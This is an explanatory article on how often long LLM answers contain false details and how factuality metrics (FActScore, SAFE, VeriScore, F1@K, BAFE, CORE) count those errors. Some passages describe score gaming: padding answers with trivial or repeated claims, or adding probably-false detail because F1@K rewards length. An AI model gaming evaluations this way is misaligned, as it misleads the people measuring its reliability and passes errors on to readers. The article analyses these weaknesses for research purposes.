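# Does more detail in AI answers mean more unnoticed errors?

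## What counts as a false detail, and why might more detail bring more of them?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text to write replies to questions and instructions. They can answer the same question with one broad sentence or a page of names, dates, figures and citations. Readers often want the detail, but each added detail is one more thing that can be wrong.

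Suppose a user asks who Albert Einstein was, and a model replies:

> Albert Einstein was a physicist, born in Ulm on 10 March 1879. He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics and died in Princeton in 1955.

All of this is true except the day of birth, which was 14 March. The reply contains six short statements (his profession, the place and date of his birth, the prize, the place and year of his death), and a reader could look up each one separately. Each such statement is a *claim*, or atomic claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring long answers, defines it as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) adds that a claim can't be split further without losing meaning, makes sense on its own, and can be checked. "He died in 1955" doesn't make sense on its own until "he" is replaced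 with "Einstein". The number of claims in an answer therefore depends partly on who splits it, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) stresses.

The birth date in the example is a *false detail*, a specific wrong claim in an answer that is otherwise mostly right. A real example appears in a biography that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached. It said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020, and the paper came out in May 2023, before the date in the biography. Errors like this are rarely grouped together where a reader could skip them. In that study, the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

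### More claims and finer claims

A model can add detail by making more claims, such as that Einstein played the violin. It can also make an existing claim more specific, for example by giving his birth date as "14 March 1879" instead of "1879". *Specificity*, or grain, is how narrowly a claim pins something down, and *coarsening* is making a claim less specific, such as by going from the day back to the year. Both ways of adding detail raise an answer's *informativeness*, which one can measure by counting claims or by asking how far they narrow the possibilities. The year leaves 365 possible days, the month about thirty, and the full date one.

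*Verifiability*, how easily a reader can check a claim against evidence, is a separate property. A birth date is very specific and easy to look up. Another PerplexityAI biography credited the actor Kang Ji-hwan with donations to "various charities and organizations over the years". That claim is vaguer and much harder to check. No single sentence in Wikipedia contradicts it, so the annotators had to read the whole page to find that it wasn't mentioned.

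For finer claims there is a strict rule. If one claim implies another, it cannot be the more probable of the two. Every possible world in which Einstein was born on 10 March 1879 is also one in which he was born in March 1879, and each of those is one in which he was born in 1879, so

$$P(\text{10 March 1879}) \le P(\text{March 1879}) \le P(\text{1879}).$$

A more precise statement is less likely to be true than a vaguer version of it, unless the extra precision adds no doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A guess at the month alone would have about a 1-in-12 chance. People often rate the more detailed statement as more likely, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

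In the Einstein answer, both "March 1879" and "1879" would have been true, and the model erred only by adding the day. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) argues that many failures of AI agents are, like this one, failures of specificity and not simply of correctness. But removing the day is not always enough. For Teixeira, "November 2023" and "2023" are just as false as the full date, and the model would have had to say "in the 2020s" to be right.

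The rule compares a claim only with the coarser claims it implies, so it does not mean that exact statements are in general less reliable than vague ones. A model may almost always get a famous person's date of birth right but usually get an obscure person's profession wrong. In Min and colleagues' data, the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure.

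### Three ways to count the errors

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. For an answer $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a trusted source $C$, Min and colleagues write it as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. The Einstein answer scores 5/6, or 83%. The *number of false claims per answer* is a plain count, here one. The *answer-level error rate* is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, and under it the Einstein answer is simply a bad one, no better than an answer with six errors out of six.

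These quantities can diverge, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The table gives figures for four models from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which reported how an AI grader with web access marked answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The percentages come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The middle column is a rough estimate calculated from the chart's number of correct claims per response.

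| Model | Claims with an error | False claims per response (estimate) | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 0.3 | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 0.6 | 11.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 1.1 | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 1.0 | 20.6% |

In the bottom two rows, o3 was very slightly more accurate per claim than GPT-4o, yet a larger share of its responses contained a major error. The gaps are small and may be noise, but o3 also made more claims per response (7.7 correct ones against 6.8), which alone could produce the reversal. The last column leaves out minor errors, while the first includes them, so the share of responses with any error must be at least as high as the share shown.

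The relevant measure depends on how the reader uses the answer. Precision matters to someone who picks out a single fact. But a reader who copies a whole biography into a reference work needs every claim to be right, so the answer-level error rate is more relevant.

### A worked example

If an answer makes twenty claims, each 95% likely to be true, the expected number of false claims is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the claims go wrong independently of each other, the chance that none is false is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With forty claims, under the same assumptions, the expected number of false claims rises to 2 and the chance that none is false falls to about 13%.

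| Answer | Expected false claims | Expected precision | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims at 95% | 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 40 claims at 95% | 2 | 95% | 13% |
| 20 claims at 95%, 20 more at 85% | 4 | 90% | 1.4% |
| 40 claims at 99% | 0.4 | 99% | 67% |

In the second row, precision is the same, but the reader gets twice as many errors and a much smaller chance of an error-free answer. In the third row, the added claims are less reliable than the original twenty. They contain three errors, while the original claims contained one, so precision falls too.

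The last row is there because 95% is now too pessimistic for some uses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing on, below 1% in each of five domains, including tax and law. Even when 99% of claims are correct, about a third of forty-claim answers would contain an error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says in a note on its results that error rates are far lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain many claims.

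The same arithmetic may explain the gap between two figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. If a response made fifteen independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, cutting that chance by a third, to 6.7%, would lower the chance of at least one error from 79% to 65%, a fall of about 19%. The fifteen and the 10% are illustrative, and longer answers from the newer model could also have produced the same pattern.

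Extra detail can also offset gains in reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a roughly 60% lower factual error rate than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts chosen because models tend to get them wrong. If the error rate per claim fell by that much, an answer with two and a half times as many claims would have the same expected number of false ones as before.

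### What happens without independence

The expected number of errors in an answer is the sum of each claim's chance of being false, whether or not the errors are independent, but the chance of an error-free answer depends heavily on independence. In the earlier example, twenty claims that are each 95% likely to be true average one false claim per answer however the errors are distributed. If the claims in an answer are always all true or all false, perhaps because the model sometimes confuses two people with the same name, then 95% of answers have no errors and 5% have twenty. If the errors are instead spread so evenly that every answer has exactly one, no answer is error-free.

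Errors in real answers seem to cluster. Min and colleagues' annotators found claims that depended on an earlier claim, and once that earlier claim proved unsupported, there was nothing left to check. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that errors and successes both occur in streaks within long answers, though this could just mean that some parts of an answer are harder than others. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested the cause more directly by changing the correctness of what a model had already written and then letting it continue. This changed the accuracy of later claims, and introducing errors lowered it more than correcting the earlier text raised it.

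When errors depend on one another, they clump, so for a given average error rate, more answers contain no errors. But if an early error also makes later claims less reliable, the average gets worse, and the 95% that the worked example assigned to every claim is too high for the later ones. OpenAI's figures don't show how strongly errors clump. If errors were independent, about 70% of o3's responses would have contained at least one, compared with the 22% in the table. But the gap could also arise because the 22% counts only major errors and because responses differ in length.

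If a model adds claims that each have some chance of being false, and the rest of the answer stays the same, the expected number of false claims must rise. This need not hold when comparing different systems. In Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI made the most claims per biography, 40.8 against 26.3 for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model without search. But because PerplexityAI could look things up, a larger share of its claims were supported, 71.5% against 42.5%. It therefore made roughly 12 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 15 for InstructGPT.

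The *share* of false claims rises with length only if the added claims are less reliable than the ones already there. If an answer has twenty claims that are each 95% likely to be true, adding twenty at 99% raises expected precision to 97%, even though the expected number of errors also rises, from 1 to 1.2. Whether the details that models add under pressure are closer to 99% or 85% reliable is an empirical question, as is whether anyone notices the false ones.

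### Saying enough and having grounds for it

Shorter answers can also leave out facts they should include. A model could reach perfect precision on Einstein by writing only that he was a physicist. Min and colleagues concede that their score can favour a model that writes fewer facts or often declines to answer. Precision should therefore be paired with *factual recall*, the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include.

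Human speakers face the same conflict, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard description of it in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under a maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. A maxim of Quality is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." The two can clash. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and the first, who would like to visit a friend on the way, asks where the friend lives. The second replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." Both know that this is less than the first person needs. The first can infer that the second doesn't know the town, and so couldn't be more exact without going beyond the evidence.

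The reply is an ordinary case of coarsening. It is true, and it lets the listener see where the speaker's knowledge stops. A *hedge* such as "probably in Nice" signals doubt but keeps the specific claim, which may still be false.

A listener who assumes that the speaker is following Grice's maxim of Quality will take an exact answer as a sign of exact knowledge. A reader may therefore take "10 March 1879" to mean that the model knew the day, whether or not it had any grounds for it. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim is liable to mislead. He also thought some maxims mattered more than others, and that undue length deserves milder criticism than saying what one believes to be false.

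People who evaluate language models have not always followed that ranking. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) points out that earlier work often treated specificity as good in itself, with instructions for human and AI raters to favour the more specific answer. A rater who follows such an instruction without looking up the date will prefer "10 March 1879" to "1879".

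## How are false claims inside a long answer counted?

Checking every detail in an answer by hand is slow, and Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to do it. Researchers who want to score thousands of answers therefore leave most of the checking to language models. Their methods follow the same basic procedure, but small choices within it can change the result a lot.

### The procedure on one biography

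Take the Einstein answer again, with a sentence added at the end:

> Albert Einstein was a physicist, born in Ulm on 10 March 1879. He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics and died in Princeton in 1955. His charm won over everyone he met.

1. A language model splits the text into claims. It finds the same six as before, plus a seventh about his charm.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
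3. A program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
4. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. The false birth date fails. The claim about his charm fails too, since no source could show that he won over everyone.
5. The program adds up the labels. With $S$ of $n$ claims supported, factual precision is $P = S/n$, here 5/7, or 71%.

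Without the last sentence, the answer scored 83%, so a remark that few readers would count as a factual error lowers the score by 12 points. FActScore extracts everything, including remarks like this one. So does SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) told the model to extract only verifiable claims and to skip opinions, advice and fiction. Under their method, the Einstein answer would probably score 83% again.

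Song and colleagues also asked three raters to compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's. Only 26 of the 360 judgements favoured SAFE. One complaint was that SAFE split sentences too finely. It turned a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so one fact could count several times.

The methods also use different sources of evidence. FActScore uses Wikipedia. SAFE runs five Google searches per claim by default, while VeriScore runs one and uses up to ten results. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to test whether longer answers are less accurate. BAFE checks each claim against a Wikipedia page first, and runs a single Google search only if that page doesn't support the claim.

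To validate BAFE, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. They took the majority vote as the truth and compared three automatic methods with it:

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

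SAFE's extra searches didn't help it here. Zhao and colleagues found that many of them returned duplicates, and suspect that the extra text distracted the labelling model. FActScore did worst, mainly because it relied on one Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is on the film's page but not Flaherty's. The comparison is a little unfair to FActScore, since it is meant to check only whether a chosen source supports a claim, while the annotators could use any source.

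Even BAFE disagreed with the annotators on about one claim in nine. Such mistakes matter less for a model's overall score, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out, than for a reader who wants to know which detail in a particular answer is false. When Min and colleagues tried several automatic judges, ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims than a judge built on a small LLaMA model. But ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, so it estimated the precision of its own biographies at 65.1%, while human annotators had found 58.3%. The LLaMA judge, combined with a second statistical check, estimated 58.7%.

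### How F1@K rewards length

Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so SAFE and VeriScore combine it with an estimate of recall. They fix a number $K$ of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and compute

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K},$$

with a score of zero if no claim is supported. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims that they extracted from all the tested models' answers in a domain. For biographies it was 26.

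One model might write a short biography with 13 claims, all supported by the evidence, while another writes a long one with 40 claims, 30 of them supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 26 | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 claims, 13 supported | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 40 claims, 30 supported | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

The long biography scores much higher, although it has ten unsupported claims and the short one has none. Even a biography with 52 claims, half of them unsupported, would tie with the short one.

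The incentive is easiest to see by simplifying the formula. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, it reduces to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}.$$

Below that limit, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than $S/(n+K)$, which is half the current score. For the short biography, this threshold is 13/39, or one in three. A model that adds a detail with a 40% chance of being right would improve its expected score, even though the detail is probably wrong. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim.

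Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer outputs. In their tests, a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 points, while a June version averaged 56.0. They attribute the newer version's lower score to its shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences, compared with 16 for the June version.

$K$ also depends on which models are compared. If the other models write more, the same answer gets a lower recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops the measure because $K$ does not reflect how many facts a complete answer needs, and instead reports precision and the number of supported claims. Other researchers still use the combined score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, computes it with GPT-5 as the judge.

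OpenAI instead deducts points for length on its health benchmarks, where graders award points for meeting a list of criteria and longer answers have more chances to meet them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a deduction of 1.47 points for each 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 on the benchmark for clinicians. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

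### Unsupported claims that may be true

The methods above usually report how many claims lack support, not how many are false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore puts them in the same "unsupported" category as the inconclusive cases.

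Some claims are too vague to check, such as one that mentions a systematic review in a named journal without saying which review. Others are specific but obscure. GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and Song and colleagues searched extensively but could neither confirm nor refute it. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence, five were subjective, and three were annotation errors.

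The choice of evidence can affect measured precision more than the choice of model does. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) checked answers only against the documents their system had retrieved for each question, and measured a precision of 13.3% for biographies by GPT-4o mini. BAFE put GPT-4o above 90% on biographies of people from the same set of 183 names. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

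A method that counts missing evidence as error will tend to penalise detailed answers too heavily, because a true but obscure detail is less likely to appear in the evidence than a well-known fact. Separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones helps. When Jafari and colleagues did so, unsupported claims were the largest group for every model, and contradictions were most common in biographies, where a source is likely to give a conflicting fact, such as a different year of birth.

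### Padding with safe claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding claims that are almost certain to be true, without making its other claims any more accurate. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial claims, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. They did the same with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. They scored the biographies using FActScore with and without their own filter, also called CORE.

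| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Padding can also hide false details. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified each supported claim in ordinary biographies with 50% probability, then added sentences from the models trained to pad. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals.

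CORE works by choosing which claims to count. It never counts two claims if one implies the other, which removes most repetition. Among the remaining options it prefers surprising claims, giving each claim $c$ the weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H),$$

where $H$ is a list of things that are true of almost anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists". A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero.

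This also affects how CORE treats specific dates. If an answer contains both "Einstein was born in 1879" and "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879", the filter can keep only one. It keeps the full date, which has the larger weight because it is less probable. Since that date is wrong, the answer gets no credit for the correct year. Ordinary FActScore would count one right claim and one wrong one.

### True claims about the wrong person

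Claims that are each true can still add up to a false account. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year is that of an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim for one of the two men, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore even though it describes a man who never existed.

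To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages, which could describe different people, and asked for a biography. To compute their corrected score, D-FActScore, they first group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. They then find the real person who best fits the group and check all of its claims against that person's page alone.

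Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies per model. Llama-13b-chat fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, and ChatGPT from 98.3% to 92.1%. Another open model, Tulu, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, which moved it ahead of Llama. Llama copied more sentences directly from the passages than Tulu did, so its individual claims were more often right, but it was worse at telling people apart.

These rates come from deliberately ambiguous names and models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often merging happens in ordinary use today. But the weakness in the scoring extends beyond these cases. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that falsely presents one true fact as the cause of another: Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, and therefore Tokyo has about 14 million people. Checking the two facts separately would miss the error.

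### Recall weighted by importance

A perfectly precise answer can still leave out the main point. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography of Mary I of England describes her exclusion from the line of succession, but not how she got back into it and became queen.

F1@K deals with omissions by counting claims, and any supported claim counts as much as any other. Jafari and colleagues instead build a list of facts that the answer should contain. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. An AI judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic ($s$). The importance of fact $k$ is

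$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha\,\frac{r_k-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s_k-1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for Einstein has four facts, with these invented ratings and $\alpha = \beta = 1$:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
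|---|---|---|---|
| He developed the theory of relativity | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| He was born in Ulm | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| He played the violin | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

The Einstein answer covers the prize and the birthplace, so its ordinary recall is 50% and its weighted recall is 3.00/5.50, or 55%. Adding either missing fact would raise ordinary recall by 25 points. Weighted recall would rise by 36 points for relativity but only 9 for the violin, so adding minor details does little to raise it.

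Jafari and colleagues found that the six models they tested were better at covering a few highly important facts than the whole list. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's unweighted recall was only slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was ten percentage points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

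They conclude that current models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for two of their three question sets, but on the third, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The method also depends on retrieval finding the important facts. The weights apply only to recall, so a wrong date for a minor award lowers precision as much as a wrong cause of death.

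### What AI companies report

AI companies publish their own error rates for new models in documents called system cards. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI checked its AI grader by having people judge the same claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors people had missed.

Errors that only the grader noticed probably don't explain all of the 25% disagreement between people and the grader, unless the sample contained unusually many claims that the grader had flagged. On ChatGPT-like prompts, the grader found errors in at most 12.9% of any model's claims, so in an ordinary sample these errors could account for only about half of the disagreement. In the other cases, people would have rejected claims that the grader accepted.

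The card also covers questions from LongFact and FActScore. For these, OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. With web access, GPT-5 got 0.8% of its claims about people or places wrong on LongFact, compared with 5.1% for o3, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. GPT-5's error rate rose when it could not browse.

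The GPT-5.2 card gives both kinds of rate for three models, as AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports. The first row below repeats the earlier GPT-5 card's figures for comparison.

| Model and card | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
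| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Even with GPT-5.2, about one response in seventeen contained a major error. The first two rows show why comparing figures from different cards is unreliable. They cover nominally the same model, but the claim-level error rate fell by three quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model itself between the two tests.

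Accuracy figures for models without web search mostly come from short questions, where the grader marks one answer and has no surrounding claims to count. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without the web. A model can also give fewer wrong answers by declining to answer more often. Of two smaller models, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, apparently because it declined about half the questions.

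Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% right on a revised version of the test, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card. None of these rates measures the share of false claims in a long answer, where the model chooses most of the facts itself. Citations are closer to that case. Human Progress reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong in literature reviews without internet access, and that it made half as many of these errors as GPT-4o.

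OpenAI's more recent figures are harder to turn into an everyday error rate because they are relative improvements, without the starting rates needed to work out how many false claims remain. Claimer's *Public evidence library* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged for errors.

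The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, uses only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. It finds substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use because the prompts are unusually hard. The section doesn't give the share of claims that are false, so an improvement could come from more reliable claims, fewer claims per answer, or both. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

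## Do longer answers contain a larger share of false claims?

Longer answers contain a larger *share* of false claims only if the added claims are less reliable than the rest. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked one model for answers of different lengths about the same subjects and checked them with their BAFE checker. The share of false claims rose with length, but only by a few percentage points.

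### GPT-4o at 100 to 500 words

They asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and to describe 140 subjects that weren't people, such as the Hendra virus. For each subject, the prompts differed only in whether they asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

The last column below is a calculation, and it assumes that the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words.

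| Task | Words requested | Precision | False claims, relative to the 100-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 100 | 94.5% | 1 |
| Biographies | 200 | 92.2% | 2.8 |
| Biographies | 500 | 90.5% | 8.6 |
| Other subjects | 100 | 98.1% | 1 |
| Other subjects | 500 | 96.9% | 8.2 |

The 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many false claims as the shorter one, although precision is only four points lower. It contains about five times as many claims, and each is 1.7 times as likely to be false (9.5% against 5.5%). Most of the increase comes from the number of claims, since there would still have been about five times as many errors if precision had stayed at 94.5%.

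The same figures give a rough error rate for the added claims. If a 100-word biography makes 20 claims, about 1.1 of them are false, and a 500-word biography makes 100 claims, of which 9.5 are false. The 80 extra claims therefore include 8.4 errors, a rate of 10.5%. For the other subjects, the rate for added claims was about 3.4%. Most of the drop in accuracy in biographies seems to come early. The second hundred words already had an error rate of about 10%, and the next three hundred were hardly worse.

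These are only averages, because each longer biography is a new text rather than an extended version of the short one. Part of the fall may also come from the scoring, since BAFE can count true but obscure details as errors.

### Why precision fell

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations. Early errors might cause later ones, the model might process long text less accurately, or it might run out of facts that it can reproduce reliably.

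To look for spreading errors, they gave each claim in an answer a value $x_t$ of 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. Subtracting the answer's own error rate from $x_t$ gives a deviation $d_t$. In an answer with $N$ claims, the correlation between claims that are $k$ places apart is then

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}.$$

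The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Results for GPT-3.5 were similar, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.18 for adjacent claims.

If 9% of claims are false overall, a correlation of 0.1 between adjacent claims means that a claim has about an 18% chance of being false right after a false one, and about an 8% chance after a true one. The increase doesn't last beyond the next claim. Adjacent claims also often come from the same sentence, so the checker can count one mistake as two false claims when it splits the sentence.

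A correlation can't show whether one error causes another, so the researchers also planted errors. They took the first sentence of a biography, such as "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942", changed the date to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The planted errors cut the precision of first sentences from 97.08% to 82.95%. In the second sentence, precision was 91.50%, compared with 92.01% in the unaltered biographies. Across all the text after the first sentence, precision was slightly higher with the planted errors, at 91.17% compared with 90.79%.

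This is good evidence that a wrong detail such as a birthday has little effect on the accuracy of later claims. But little else in Ford's biography depends on his birthday, so a false profession or nationality might lead to more errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, found that introduced errors lowered the accuracy of later claims.

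To test the second explanation, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words on a person's early life and then 200 words on their career, and scored only the career section. Its precision was 92.50% after a short first section and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When the first section covered the person's private life instead, precision rose slightly as that section grew, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

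So a few hundred words of preceding text make no visible difference, but much longer texts may. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models long documents and asked them about things that don't exist. One model, GLM 4.6, invented answers to 7% of these questions when given 32,000 tokens (word pieces) of text, and to 70% when given 200,000. A few models improved with more text, and the models had not written any of the text themselves.

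The third test kept the length fixed and varied how deeply the model had to go into one topic. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on career. Precision was 86.02% when each answer kept to one topic and 88.27% when it covered two. For the other pairs of topics, precision was up to 2.86 points higher when each answer covered both.

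Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, then fills the remaining space with less certain information, which they call facts exhaustion. Since the answers were equally long in both conditions, length alone can't explain the difference. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect because they couldn't examine GPT-4o's internal knowledge.

A training experiment fits this account. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained a model with a reward based on retrieved evidence, and the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Before the training, an average biography had contained about nine correct claims and about 21 false ones.

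One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits less well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. They present this as a false detail that came with the extra length, but the 100-word biography had already dated the same appointment to February 2010. GPT-4o gave a worse answer about a fact it had already used, rather than running out of facts.

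### The same facts, asked alone and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tested how often this happens by asking for the same facts in short and long answers. It used five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least viewed. Sixteen small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered the questions one at a time and also answered all five about an article in a single reply.

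Of the 16 models, 14 were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time than in one combined reply. The other two, the smallest, did badly either way. For about three quarters of the facts, a model was right both times or wrong both times. In most of the remaining cases, it was right when it answered the question alone and wrong in the combined reply. Running out of facts can't explain those cases, because the questions determined which facts the reply had to contain.

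The paper also examined four of the models by switching off components one by one to see which of them an answer relied on. The sets of components a model relied on in the two formats were more similar when it got a fact right in both than when it got the fact right in only one. The differences were modest, but they suggest that a small model doesn't always retrieve a fact the same way when it has to fit it into a longer reply.

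Within the combined replies, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. Longer replies may not be the reason, because an AI model wrote the questions from the articles and may have tended to start with the basic ones. The drop shows an effect of position only if the fifth questions are no harder than the first when a model answers each one separately.

In the streaks mentioned earlier, the next answer was correct 57% of the time after four correct answers in a row, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. The paper interprets this as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. But answers can be correlated without affecting each other.

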